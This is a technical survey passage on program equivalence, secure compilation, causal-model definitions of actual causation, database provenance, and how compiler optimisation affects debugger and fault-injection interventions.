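In one of Felleisen's examples, a new construct makes unreachable code reachable. The fragment receives a procedure p from its context and calls it on two arguments, a procedure and the number 0. It evaluates an expression E only if p returns 1 for the procedure and 0 for the number. In Felleisen's small version of Scheme, no p can do this. To return different results, p would have to use its argument, but a program gets stuck if it does arithmetic on a procedure or tries to call a number. Replacing E with an infinite loop therefore makes no difference in any context. Felleisen then adds Lisp's conditional, which treats 0 as false and every other value as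 true. Now p can return 1 if its argument is true and 0 if it is false, and E runs. An optimiser that deleted E would therefore be correct only for the language without this conditional.

Some additions break nothing. Felleisen's small Scheme can already define a conditional that accepts only 0 and 1 as tests, so adding one as a primitive leaves every equivalence intact. Nor does his theorem work in reverse. Adding pairs to a simply typed language gives programmers something they couldn't define before, but the type system prevents contexts from using pairs to probe old fragments. (With types, a new construct can even make two fragments newly equivalent. This happens only when no valid program could have contained them before, and his definition doesn't count such fragments as equivalent.)

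### Contexts that read code

Some versions of Lisp have had fexprs, procedures that receive their arguments as unevaluated code. Suppose `is_sum` is a fexpr that returns 1 if its argument is written as a sum and 0 otherwise. Then `is_sum(2 + 2)` is 1 and `is_sum(4)` is 0, so `2 + 2` and `4` are no longer contextually equivalent, and constant folding is no longer a correct optimisation.

In 1998, Mitchell Wand proved that if we add fexprs to the lambda calculus, two terms are contextually equivalent only if they are identical up to the names of their bound variables, as summarised in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* (DAY, 2012). *Explicit evaluation* (John Shutt, 2013) reduces the proof to one observation. If some context turns whatever is in its hole into data that records the code, then two different pieces of code give different outputs in that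 context, so they aren't equivalent. The names of bound variables make no difference in Wand's system because his encoding of code as data doesn't record them. In JavaScript, however, functions can return their own source text, including the names, so even renaming a local variable can change what a program does.

Shutt thinks the collapse depends on a convention of Wand's language, which evaluates every expression unless something marks it as data. In Shutt's vau-calculus, an expression is data unless something marks it for evaluation, and once it is marked, no context can stop the evaluation or inspect the code first. The expressions `2 + 2` and `4` are still different pieces of data, but "evaluate `2 + 2` in the standard environment" and "evaluate `4` in the standard environment" are equivalent. Shutt accepts that Wand's relation is trivial in the vau-calculus too, since it compares unmarked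 source code, which contexts may inspect. Shutt's relation differs because it compares code that is already committed to run.

The timing of the inspection also matters. Ordinary Lisp has a quote operator that turns code into data. DAY cites a remark from the 1980s by the computer scientist Albert Meyer that this seems safe, because quote acts while Lisp is parsing the program rather than running it. Shutt explains that a preprocessor can replace each quoted expression, before the program starts, with instructions for building the corresponding list of symbols. No general quoting operation is then left at run time for a context to use.

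### Attackers below the source language

An attacker who links hostile machine code to a compiled program can do things that no caller in the source language could. Secure compilation aims to make the source language's protections hold against attackers who act at this lower level. One of its goals is full abstraction. A compiler is fully abstract if two source fragments are contextually equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. Leroy's theorem for CompCert compares complete programs, so it doesn't cover hostile code linked in afterwards.

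One half of full abstraction follows from ordinary correctness. If a source context separates P from Q, we can compile the context as well, and the result will separate the compiled fragments. The other half is harder, because the source equivalences have to survive contexts written directly in machine code. Here are two functions that take a Boolean b:

```
P:  return b

Q:  if b then return true
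    else return false
```

P and Q are equivalent in the source language, since b is always true or false. A typical compiler stores b in a byte, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and treats any nonzero byte as true in a test. But machine code can pass in the byte 2, in which case P returns 2 and Q returns 1. The compiler can restore the equivalence by adding a check that rejects every byte except 0 and 1 wherever outside code can call in.

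Private data causes a similar problem. Suppose one counter object stores its count n, and another stores −n and flips the sign when a caller asks for the count. Callers in the source language can't tell them apart. After three increments, an attacker who can read memory will find 3 in one and −3 in the other. To prevent this, the compiled program needs memory that other code can't read, and it must clear private values from the registers before returning. It must also stop attackers from jumping into the middle of a function and skipping the checks at the start.

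These defences slow the program whenever control passes between trusted and untrusted code, and isolating memory requires hardware support, operating-system support or extra checks in the code. The correctness proof is also harder. A standard approach is to show that, for every machine-code attacker that distinguishes two compiled fragments, some source context distinguishes the originals.

Full abstraction is much harder to achieve if attackers can measure time. Suppose time isn't observable in the source language, so that all correct sorting routines are equivalent there. A fully abstract compiler would then have to make slow and fast routines take equally long. Its designers can avoid this by treating time as unobservable in the compiled code too, but then the guarantee no longer covers timing attacks.

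Even a fully abstract compiler may rearrange a program's internal steps. If attackers can't reach `u`, the compiler can replace A with B. It may also remove duplicate computations that guard against voltage glitches, because no source context can cause a glitch. To prevent this, the source semantics would have to let contexts cause glitches.

### Bisimulation under intervention

A definition of equivalence can also include interventions. *Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) defines equivalence this way for systems made of components, such as the login service and the database behind a website. Each component has a current behaviour and a rule that determines its next behaviour from its current one and those of certain other components. At each step, one component applies its rule. An intervention permanently replaces the rules of some components, but each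 new rule may use only the behaviours of components that the old one could use.

Bisimulation under intervention extends bisimulation, which compares two systems step by step. Two states are bisimilar if the same basic facts hold in both and each step that either system can take has a matching step in the other, leading to states that are again bisimilar. Bisimulation under intervention also requires that for every intervention on either system, there is an intervention on the other that makes the two resulting systems bisimilar under intervention.

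Ordinary bisimulation covers only the states that systems reach without intervention. In the earlier constant-folding example, `width` is 4, x is 3 and `area` is 19. If each variable is a component that can recompute its value at any time, recomputing any of them changes nothing in either the original program or the folded one, so the two are bisimilar. Now suppose an intervention replaces the rule for `width` with one that makes it 5. In the original program, recomputing `area` gives 19 before `width` changes and 28 afterwards. In the folded program, the rule for `area` can depend only on x and the current value of `area`, which are 3 and 19 both times. No replacement rule could return 19 the first time and 28 the second, so the two programs are not bisimilar under intervention.

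Chakraborty and colleagues pair this definition with a logic whose formulas can express what is true now, what may or must be true after a step, and what some intervention could make true. Another connective states that a system divides into two overlapping parts, connected only through their shared components, with one formula true of each part. The main theorem is that systems bisimilar under intervention satisfy the same formulas.

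The proof starts with the simplest formulas and works up, using the corresponding clause of the definition for each connective. If the formula "some intervention makes φ true" holds of the first system, the new clause provides a matching intervention on the second. Since φ is a shorter formula, the proof has already established that it has the same truth value in the two resulting systems.

The converse is true of systems with finitely many components and behaviours, for formulas without the dividing connective. Suppose an intervention on the first system has a result that no intervention on the second can match. The second system has only finitely many possible interventions, and after each one it fails some formula that the altered first system satisfies. If we join those formulas with "and" to form φ, then "some intervention makes φ true" holds of the first system but not of the second.

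The definition is weaker than it looks, because the matching intervention doesn't have to be the same one. Compare these two lines:

```
area := width * width + x
area := width + 12 + x
```

With `width` at 4 and x at 3, both programs give 19. If we set `width` to 5, the first gives 28 and the second gives 20. Yet the two are bisimilar under intervention, because when we change the rule for `width` in the first, we may respond by changing the rules for both `width` and `area` in the second, which makes the programs identical. The new clause adds no restriction whenever two systems start in the same state and have the same components, and each component's rule depends on the same other components in both systems.

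That is too weak for claims about particular interventions, which Chakraborty and colleagues need in their own example. After a database fault brings down a website's front end, repairing the database or serving cached pages guarantees recovery, but serving stale profile data doesn't. We could preserve such claims by requiring the same intervention on both systems and letting formulas name it. The inductive proof that equivalent systems satisfy the same formulas would still work.

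### Splitting an action in two

Concurrency researchers have faced a similar choice of equivalence since the 1980s. Let P be a system that performs actions a and b in parallel, and let Q be one that performs either a then b, or b then a. Interleaving semantics treats parallel actions as happening one at a time in some order, so P and Q are equivalent. Suppose a consists of two smaller actions, a1 followed by a2. Then P can perform a1, then b, then a2, but Q can't, because it always finishes one action before starting the other. *Equivalence Notions for Concurrent Systems and Refinement of Actions* (van Glabbeek and Goltz, 1989) uses this example, taken from earlier work, to show that interleaving equivalences are not preserved under refinement, the replacement of an action by smaller ones.

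Compilers make refinements of this kind. On a 32-bit processor, a compiler may split a single assignment to a 64-bit variable into two writes, and another thread can read the variable between them. Two programs that were equivalent when the assignment was indivisible may then behave differently.

Recording which actions can happen at the same moment only partly repairs the semantics. It separates P from Q, since only P can perform a and b together. But van Glabbeek and Goltz found two other systems that are equivalent by this standard, yet once an action c is split into c1 and c2, only one of them can perform c1, a, b and c2 in that order.

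Another idea was to first split every action into a beginning and an end, then use interleaving as before. According to *Bisimulations Respecting Duration and Causality for the Non-interleaving Applied π-Calculus* (2022), this was a common argument in the early 1990s, until van Glabbeek and Frits Vaandrager showed that no amount of splitting makes an interleaving semantics preserve everything one wants from a causal semantics.

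An equivalence can distinguish P from Q by recording which events depend on which. An event structure is a set of events, each labelled with an action, together with a causal order and a record of which events exclude each other. In P, the events a and b are unordered. In Q, either a causes b or b causes a. History-preserving bisimulation matches two systems step by step, as ordinary bisimulation does, but also keeps a one-to-one pairing of the events that have happened so far. Paired events must have the same label and the same "causal history" (*Reduction of Event Structures under History Preserving Bisimulation*, 2014). Each step adds a pair without changing the earlier ones. P and Q fail this test once both actions have happened, because b depends on a in one of Q's runs and never does in P.

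To see why the relation survives refinement, suppose we split a into a1 and a2 in two related systems. Partway through a run, some of the original events are complete and others have only started. We keep the old pairing and require paired events to have progressed equally far. If the first system continues a half-finished event, the second continues its partner. If the first system starts a new event, everything that event depends on must be complete. The new event's partner depends on the partners of those completed events, which are also complete, so the second system can start it.

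The argument would fail if we could redo the pairing at every step, since an event might then lose its partner partway through. Van Glabbeek and Goltz consider a weaker relation that requires the two histories to have the same shape but doesn't keep the pairing fixed, and it doesn't survive refinement.

A stricter relation, hereditary history-preserving bisimulation, also lets us undo events. If we undo the latest event in one system, we must be able to undo its partner in the other and still have a match. Van Glabbeek and Goltz (2001), in *Refinement of actions and equivalence notions for concurrent systems*, found that only the two finest of the causal bisimulations they considered survive refinement. Bernardo, Esposito and Mezzina (2025), in *Hereditary History-Preserving Bisimilarity*, describe the history-preserving relation as the coarsest, and the hereditary one as the finest, that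 survives refinement while respecting causality, choice and their interaction, and ignoring choices between identical alternatives. Both relations therefore equate "do a" with "choose between a and an identical a", so protecting causal order doesn't require comparing program texts.

Being able to undo events isn't always enough to reveal their causal order. For example, one system might perform a twice in parallel and another might perform it twice in sequence. If we see only labels, undoing the two events looks the same in both systems, because one a disappears and then the other. Bernardo and colleagues therefore count the events that a system could undo next. After both events, the parallel system has two such events and the sequential system has only one, the later event. They prove that matching forward and backward steps and comparing these counts is equivalent to the full hereditary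 relation, provided that no two events that have the same label and exclude each other are both concurrent with a third event.

We can apply history-preserving bisimulation to the programs in the last section by treating each assignment as an event, labelled with its variable, that depends on the assignments whose results it uses. A compiler may then swap two assignments that don't use each other's results. It may not replace `b := g(x)` with `b := a`, because `b` would then depend on `a`, and it may not replace `width` with its value in the formula for `area`. But it may replace `width * width + x` with `width + 12 + x`, since the events and their order stay the same, even though setting `width` to 5 now gives 20 instead of 28. So an equivalence can preserve which events depend on which without preserving the effects of intervening on them.

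## Can actual causes be defined so that rewriting does not change them?

In an earlier example, merging two calls to the same function turned an actual cause into a non-cause, although the program's output stayed the same on every input. We could conclude that actual causes depend on how a program is written, not only on the function it computes. Or we could reject the definition of "actual cause" and look for one that such rewriting does not affect, as Gössler and colleagues recommend.

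### Halpern's definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave the definition behind the earlier examples. It simplifies one that he had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular run if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happen in that run.
2. There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome does not happen if we set X to x′ and hold the variables in W at the values they actually had.
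3. X can stand for several variables at once, but then no smaller selection of them may pass the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test that lawyers use: but for the event, the outcome would not have happened. Holding variables fixed matters when a backup is ready, as Billy was in the earlier rock-throwing example. Suppose that he and Suzy now both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers gets there first:

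```
suzy_hits  := suzy
billy_hits := billy and not suzy_hits
shatters   := suzy_hits or billy_hits
```

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, but it is still a cause, because the bottle survives if we set `suzy` to 0 and hold `billy_hits` at its actual value of 0. Billy's throw is not a cause. If Suzy throws and Billy doesn't, her rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

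The third condition matters when a cause consists of several events. If lightning and a dropped match would each have started a forest fire, changing either one alone leaves the forest burning, so the cause is the two events together. The lightning, the match and somebody's sneeze together are not a cause, because the lightning and the match meet the other conditions without the sneeze. Under the older definition, the lightning was a cause by itself, because we could test it in a scenario where nobody dropped the match. Halpern ruled out this test by letting us hold variables only at values they actually had.

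### One lamp, two programs

Gössler and colleagues object that this definition gives different answers for logically equivalent models. They use the philosopher Brad Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1.

```
Lamp 1                       Lamp 2

lamp := A = B or B = C       N1   := no switch is at 1
        or A = C             N0   := no switch is at 0
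                             Nneg := no switch is at -1
                             lamp := N1 or N0 or Nneg
```

Three switches leave one of the three positions empty exactly when two of them share a position, so the programs agree on all 27 settings. When A is at 1 and B and C are both at −1, the lamp is on. Moving either B or C to 0 would turn it off, so B = −1 and C = −1 are causes in both programs. Moving only A would leave it on.

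In Lamp 1, A = 1 is not a cause, because the lamp stays on whatever position A is in, as long as the other switches keep their positions. Lamp 2 has more variables that we can hold fixed.

| Lamp 2, with B and C at −1 | N1 | N0 | Nneg | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, as it actually was | 0 | 1 | 0 | On |
| A moved to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | On |
| A moved to 0, N1 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |

When A changes to 0, N0 drops to 0 and N1 keeps the lamp on instead. But if N1 is held at its actual value of 0, the lamp goes off. So A = 1 is a cause of the lamp being on in Lamp 2.

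Gössler and colleagues respond that a causal analysis should depend on a model's semantics and not its syntax, so that the result doesn't change with how the model is described. They also want the analysis to be robust under contextual equivalence, so that it identifies the same observable event after a component is replaced with a contextually equivalent one.

Gössler and colleagues want such a definition for practical purposes, such as establishing whether an infusion pump or its safety interlock caused an overdose. Engineers build these systems by refining an abstract specification into an implementation, and they would like to find a cause in the smaller specification and then trace it into the larger implementation. Gössler and colleagues also complain that researchers have mostly tested definitions of causation against intuitions about a few textbook examples, then patched them when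 a new example appeared. They would prefer to settle the requirements for a definition first.

The lamps differ in which variables they have, so "syntax" is not quite the right word for the difference. If we write Lamp 2 on a single line by putting its three conditions straight into the formula for `lamp`, then A = 1 is not a cause, because there is no N1 to hold fixed. Halpern's test uses only the function that determines each variable from the others, so adding or removing a variable can change the result, but rewording a formula never does.

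### The price of the demand

Suppose a definition is robust under contextual equivalence, and only the throws and the bottle are observable. The program for Suzy and Billy computes "suzy or billy". If Billy had thrown harder, we would swap the names in the program, but it would still compute the same thing. The two programs are contextually equivalent, so when both children throw, the definition has to give the same causes for both programs. It can't make Suzy's throw the cause in the first and Billy's in the second.

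Gössler and colleagues could answer that we can also observe whether each rock hits, which would make the two programs inequivalent. But then someone who cares about A could ask to observe N1.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) draw a general lesson from the rock-throwing example. To argue that one of two rival events was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. If two people shoot at a victim from different sides, the variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

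### Does N1 count?

Halpern (2014) had already discussed the lamp in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, where he treats the two formulas as different stories about it. He notes that adding a variable to a model commits us to being able to intervene on it. We can imagine N1 as a detector wired to the lamp. If the detector sticks at 0, moving A from 1 to 0 turns the lamp off. Lamp 1 has no detector, so no fault in it has this effect. The two models are therefore equivalent only if we ignore interventions on N1.

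Extra variables don't always change the answer. A third program could have one variable for each of the three positions, set to 1 if at least two switches are in that position. It would turn the lamp on if any of these variables is 1. When B and C are at −1, the variable for −1 is 1 whatever A's position. So A = 1 is not a cause in this program, which computes the same function as the other two.

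The reply is weaker if N1 corresponds to nothing physical. Halpern says such variables can still help a modeller structure a story, but Halpern and Hitchcock require that the values of different variables not be logically related. This rules out having one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says "hello" loudly, since we can't set the second to "yes" and the first to "no". If N1 = 0 means that some switch is at 1, then holding N1 at 0 with the switches at 0, −1 and −1 is the same kind of contradiction. The objection doesn't apply to a running program in which N1 is a memory cell, because a cell can hold a wrong value. It does apply once a compiler has removed the cell and N1 is only a description of the switches.

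Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once we have chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are right, but that no choice of variables is uniquely correct. They accept that judgements of actual causation are therefore partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, prefer to take this dependence on the level of detail as a sign that our causal judgements rely on the internal structure of a process, which a model should then represent explicitly. They concede that some people may see the dependence as a deficiency.

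### Adding more variables

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest one way to tell whether a model has enough variables: keep adding more and see whether the answer stops changing. Halpern's 2014 paper makes this precise by calling a larger model a conservative extension of a smaller one if every intervention on the smaller model's variables has the same effect on those variables in both. Lamp 2 is a conservative extension of Lamp 1.

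Halpern proved that, under the older definition, whether one event is a cause of another can alternate forever as variables are added to the model. Suppose two unrelated events, P and Q, both happen. We add a variable X that is actually 1, and specify that Q doesn't happen if P doesn't happen and X is 0. Changing only the original variables never shows this dependence, because X stays at 1. But the older definition lets us suppose that X is 0, so P becomes a cause of Q. Adding another variable can make P no longer a cause, adding one more can make it a cause again, and so on.

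Under the 2015 definition, the verdict on a single event can't alternate like this. If an event passes the test in the smaller model, we can hold the same variables at the same values in any conservative extension, and changing the event will prevent the outcome there too. So a conservative extension can add single-event causes but never remove them. If a compiler deletes some variables and leaves the others' responses to intervention unchanged, any single-event cause in the compiled program is also a cause in the source, but the source may have others, as Lamp 2 does.

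Halpern found a way to stop added variables from creating causes. We rule out any scenario less normal than what actually happened, and count it as abnormal for an added variable to violate its own equation. He calls this a strong assumption, though often a reasonable one. If we combined it with the 2015 definition, A = 1 would no longer be a cause in Lamp 2, because the scenario needed to show that it is one keeps N1 at 0, which violates N1's equation. But if we started from a model containing only the throws and the bottle, and then added the hits, Suzy's throw would not be a cause either. Showing that it is one requires a scenario in which Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, yet Billy's rock doesn't hit either.

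### Beckers's equivalence

Perhaps the mistake is to call the two lamps equivalent. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) asks when two models with different variables agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share, and proposes a functional condition and a structural one.

The functional condition requires two models to agree on which values of their shared variables are sufficient for which others. Values are directly sufficient for a result if they produce it however we set all the other variables, and sufficient if a chain of such steps leads to it. In Lamp 1, B and C both being at −1 is directly sufficient for the lamp to be on. The lamps fail the condition because this isn't sufficient in Lamp 2, where it guarantees that Nneg is 0, but whether N0 or N1 is 1 depends on A, so no chain of guaranteed values reaches the lamp. The third program, which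 looks for two switches in the same position, is functionally equivalent to Lamp 1, because B and C being at −1 guarantees the value of the variable for −1, which guarantees that the lamp is on.

Beckers's structural condition requires equivalent models to agree on ancestry, both in general and in each actual run. One variable is an ancestor of another if changing its value can change the other's value through a series of steps. In the actual run of Lamp 2, changing A from 1 to 0 changes N0 from 1 to 0. With N1 and Nneg held at their actual values, this change in N0 turns the lamp off. Lamp 1 has no such series of steps, so the lamps also fail the structural condition.

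Beckers thinks a good definition of actual causation should give the same answers for equivalent models. The lamps are not a counterexample, because they are not equivalent in his sense. The two versions of the rock-throwing story are not equivalent in his sense either, although they are contextually equivalent. When Suzy is faster, her throw is sufficient for the bottle to break, but Billy's is not, because whether his rock hits also depends on her throw. When Billy is faster, the reverse is true.

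Beckers also turns conservative extension into a kind of equivalence, but he considers it too weak. One of his examples replaces `b := a and not c; y := b or c` with `y := a or c`, a simplification that a compiler might well make. The two versions agree about every intervention on a, c and y. But Beckers counts a = 1 as sufficient for y = 1 only in the second version, because in the first c can block the route from a to y through b.

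Beckers's structural condition may be too strict even for his own purposes. He wants `e := 2 * c` to count as equivalent to a program that copies c into a and b and then computes `e := a + b`. If c changes from 1 to 0 in the second program and we follow the change through a while holding b at 1, e falls from 2 to 1. No series of steps in the first program takes e from 2 to 1, so the condition, read literally, does not count the two programs as equivalent.

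### Doing without the graph

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) keeps the idea of holding facts fixed but drops the requirement that those facts be values of variables in a causal model. Its definition applies wherever we can evaluate statements of the form "if A were true, B would be true". This includes the models that philosophers use, where such a statement is true if B holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds.

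We first choose a list of formulas that we may hold fixed. An event is a cause of an outcome if both are true and the list contains a true formula F such that, if the event were false and F were still true, the outcome would be false. As before, a minimality condition excludes causes with unnecessary parts. In causal models, if the list consists of statements like "B = −1" and their conjunctions, this definition gives the same causes as Halpern's 2015 definition.

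In the lamp example, whether A = 1 is a cause depends on which statements are on the list. If the list contains only statements about the positions of individual switches, A = 1 is not a cause. Suppose we add "some switch is at 1". If A moves away from 1, this statement stays true only if B or C moves to 1. One possibility is A at 0, B at 1 and C at −1, which turns the lamp off. In causal models, Halpern and Pass require only one such possibility to have the result, so A = 1 becomes a cause. The added statement is true exactly when N1 is 0, but we can use it even if no program contains N1.

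This definition can meet Gössler and colleagues' demand. If the list mentions only the switches and the lamp, Lamp 1 and Lamp 2 yield the same causes, because they agree about every intervention on those variables. But someone has to choose the list, and a careless choice gives bad results. Halpern and Pass show that Billy's throw becomes a cause if we may hold fixed that at least one of the two rocks didn't hit. If we allow arbitrary combinations with "or", any event that happened counts as a cause of any outcome that happened. The formula "the event happened or the outcome didn't" is then true, and if it had stayed true without the event, the outcome would not have happened either.

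### Where a database answer comes from

Database researchers have faced the same problem and sorted their concepts by whether rewriting changes them. Database systems usually replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) points out that this can change an answer's provenance, the account of how the answer arose from the stored data. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced the answer's presence, from where-provenance, the location from which the query copied the answer.

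Take a table with two rows:

| Row | Person | Home | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Ann | Leeds | Leeds |
| r2 | Bob | York | Leeds |

We want the cities where somebody both lives and works. Query 1 finds the rows whose home and work cities match and returns the home city. Query 2 returns the work city from the same rows. Query 3 also starts from these rows, but then finds every row with the same work city and returns the work city from those. If we ignore duplicates, the three queries give the same answer on every table. For this table, the answer is Leeds.

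| Query | Witness basis | Minimal witness basis | Where-provenance of "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {r1} | {r1} | Ann's home |
| 2 | {r1} | {r1} | Ann's work |
| 3 | {r1}, {r1, r2} | {r1} | Ann's work, Bob's work |

A witness is a set of rows that is enough to produce the answer. The witness basis, one form of why-provenance, contains the witnesses that a query puts together. Query 3 combines Ann's row with Bob's, so its witness basis includes the set of both rows. The minimal witness basis leaves out any witness that contains a smaller one. Rewriting a query does not change its minimal witness basis, at least for queries like these, which only combine rows and test for equality. Whether a set of rows is a minimal witness depends only on what the query returns on that set and its subsets, and equivalent queries return the same thing on every table. In this report's terms, claims about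 minimal witnesses are extensional.

Where-provenance does not survive rewriting, since Queries 1 and 2 copy the city from different columns. Later researchers made it survive by pooling the locations from all equivalent queries, an approach called default-all. *Default-all is dangerous!* (2011) objects that this brings in irrelevant data. In the example, default-all makes Bob's workplace a source of the answer because of Query 3, although Bob lives in York and the question was about people who live and work in the same city. The paper proposes a narrower alternative.

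Pooling would be worse for actual causes. Suppose we counted an event as a cause if it was one in any program that computes the same function. Here is a fourth program for the lamp:

```
p := A
q := A
lamp := (A = B or B = C or A = C) and p = q
```

The copies p and q always match unless someone intervenes, so the lamp behaves as before. But if we hold q at 1 and move A to 0, the copies differ and the lamp goes off, so A = 1 is a cause. We can add the same check to any program and any input, returning a different output if the copies don't match. Every input value would then be a cause of every output, provided that each could have been different. (Chips that compute a value twice to detect voltage glitches contain a check of this kind. By Halpern's definition, their input can be an actual cause of the alarm staying silent.)

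We could instead count only events that are causes in every program for the function. The single inputs that qualify are exactly those that pass the but-for test. The test holds nothing fixed, so its result depends only on the function. An input that fails the test is not a cause in the one-line program that computes the output directly. The only other things to hold fixed in that program are the remaining inputs, which wouldn't have changed anyway, and the output itself. Under this definition, B = −1 and C = −1 are still causes in the lamp example, but neither throw is a cause in the bottle example.

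## How closely do interventions on compiled code match the source in practice?

The examples so far show how compilers may affect causal claims, but not how much real compilers do so. A direct test would set the same variable to the same value in an optimised and an unoptimised build, then compare what happens next. Studies of debuggers, simulated hardware faults and deliberate edits to source code have used similar tests, but not this exact one.

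Most of these studies use the C compilers gcc and clang, which have numbered optimisation levels. Level -O0 turns optimisation off, and -O1 to -O3 are increasingly aggressive. Level -Og is a milder setting for debugging, and -Os optimises for small program size.

### Setting a variable in a debugger

A debugger lets a programmer pause a program, read its variables and change them. Optimisation can interfere with all of this. Consider a program that prints two numbers:

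```
total := x + 1
print(x)
total := total * 2
print(total)
```

The first print doesn't use `total`, so an optimiser may move the doubling before it. If x is 3 and we pause at the first print, `total` should be 4, but the debugger may show 8. If we then set `total` to 10, the source program would go on to print 20, but the optimised program prints 10 because it has already done the doubling.

A variable is noncurrent if the debugger shows a value other than the one the source implies at that point, for instance because the compiler has moved or dropped an assignment. In 1982, John Hennessy proposed algorithms for detecting noncurrent variables and, in some circumstances, recovering their expected values. Copperman and McDowell (1992) pointed out in *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"* that some of his assumptions needed revision because compilers and debuggers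 had changed.

Modern compilers produce debugging information that records, for each variable and each stretch of code, where the value is or how to compute it. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, give the example of a variable that the compiled program doesn't store for part of its lifetime. The debugger computes its value by subtracting one register from another and dividing by 4. If the registers hold 120 and 100, it shows 5. To set the variable to 6, we would have to raise the first register to 124 or lower the second to 96, and either change would affect any other code that uses that register.

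So we can't always set a variable that we can read. Stinnett and Kell classify variables by whether the compiled program stores them, whether it still needs them, and whether a debugger could compute their values. The last column of this table follows from this classification.

| Variable in the compiled program | Could a debugger show it? | Effect of setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, and later code uses it | Yes | Changes whatever later code reads from that location |
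| Stored, but no later code uses it | Yes | None on the output |
| Not stored, but computable from other values | Yes, with complete debugging information | No location of its own to write to |
| Neither stored nor computable | No | No location to write to |

An unoptimised build usually keeps each variable in its own memory slot for as long as it is in scope, so changing the variable in a debugger normally has the effect the source suggests. Optimisation can break this. After constant folding, for example, we may still be able to change `width`, but `area` won't change, even though the source computes it from `width`.

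### How many variables remain visible?

Assaiante, D'Elia and colleagues (2022), in *Where Did My Variable Go?*, compiled 5,000 randomly generated C programs with five versions each of gcc and clang, at levels from -Og to -O3 and at -Os. They counted the source lines where a debugger could stop and the variables whose values it could show there, and compared these counts with those from an unoptimised build. The -Og level generally kept the most lines, although recent versions of clang had begun to remove some loops even at that level. Taking lines and variables together, gcc kept substantially more than clang at -Og and -O1, and slightly more at other levels.

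Some of the losses are unavoidable, because the optimised program no longer contains the value. Others are mistakes in the debugging information. To find these mistakes, Assaiante and colleagues looked for places where a variable should be visible. For example, a compiler must pass the right values to a function it knows nothing about, so a variable used as an argument should be visible at the call. In 1,000 programs, they found 84 places where clang's output broke this rule and 282 where gcc's did. Another rule is that constants and unaltered variables should be visible where they help to compute a value for global storage. Clang's output broke this rule in 885 places and gcc's in 227.

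Developers confirmed 24 of the bugs the researchers reported, including three in debuggers rather than compilers. In one gcc bug, the debugger reported a variable `j` as "optimized out". When the researchers moved the assignment to `j` to an earlier line, its value became visible, although gcc produced the same machine code. The message can therefore result from the debugging information rather than the program itself. Fixing another gcc bug halved the gap between -O1 and -Og in the share of variables available.

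Stinnett and Kell repeated the study on the same 5,000 programs with a different baseline. An unoptimised build lets the debugger display a variable's memory slot before the program has stored anything there, so using it as the baseline makes optimised builds look worse than they are. They counted only the lines where a variable already had a value, and found the same trends, with somewhat more variables available. They also measured the version-control program Git, compiled with Clang 15 and GCC 13. Every optimisation level above -O0 significantly reduced the share of lines at which variables were visible. Even a build whose only optimisation was to move variables from memory into registers reduced that share by a sizeable amount.

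A visible value may still be wrong. In one case that Stinnett and Kell describe, a program loaded a value from memory into a variable it never used. Clang removed the load and recorded that the debugger should read the memory location instead. If the program later stored something else there, the debugger showed the new value as though it belonged to the old variable. The developers decided to show nothing, since they generally consider wrong information worse than none. (If a debugger had treated that location as the variable's own, setting an unused variable would have overwritten data that other code might read.)

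Researchers can look for wrong values by comparing optimised and unoptimised builds. *Who is Debugging the Debuggers?* (2020) extends these checks beyond variables, because earlier work had assumed that line numbers were right, when they often aren't. *Literate Tracing* (2025) reports that the debugger GDB sometimes shows the effects of a line at an earlier or later one, and that some source lines have no location in the compiled program. An instruction such as "pause at line 12 and set x to 5" may then not correspond to any moment in the run.

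These problems also affect automated debugging. *DebugHarness* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses a debugger to diagnose and repair security flaws. At -O2 and -O3, missing variables and imprecise line numbers can cause the model to misdiagnose a flaw. Lowering the optimisation level often helps, but some flaws appear only in optimised code.

The visibility figures don't measure how many interventions still work, because the debugger misses some variables that are still in the program and shows others that have no effect.

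### Flipping bits at two levels

A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a processor and corrupt a value. In fault injection, engineers simulate such errors to find out how well a program withstands them. Each simulated error is an intervention that overrides one value, once, and lets the program continue. Engineers can inject the error into the machine code or into the compiler's intermediate code, a form between the source and the machine code that is easier to relate to the source. If the effects are the same at both levels, the last stage of compilation hasn't changed them.

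Wei, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults*, built LLFI, which flips bits in the intermediate code of LLVM (the compiler framework that includes clang), and PINFI, which flips them in x86 machine code. They ran both tools on six programs, with the same standard optimisations. For each program, each tool made 1,000 flips across all instructions and 1,000 in each of four narrower classes, such as arithmetic or comparisons. They counted only errors that the program later read, and recorded whether it crashed, silently produced a wrong output or was unaffected.

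The two tools' rates of silently wrong outputs agreed to within sampling error on most programs, but their crash rates often differed. Across all kinds of instruction, errors crashed the image-rendering program raytrace 44% of the time with LLFI and 27% with PINFI. The largest gap was for arithmetic instructions in the compression program bzip2, where the crash rate was 23% with LLFI and 63% with PINFI.

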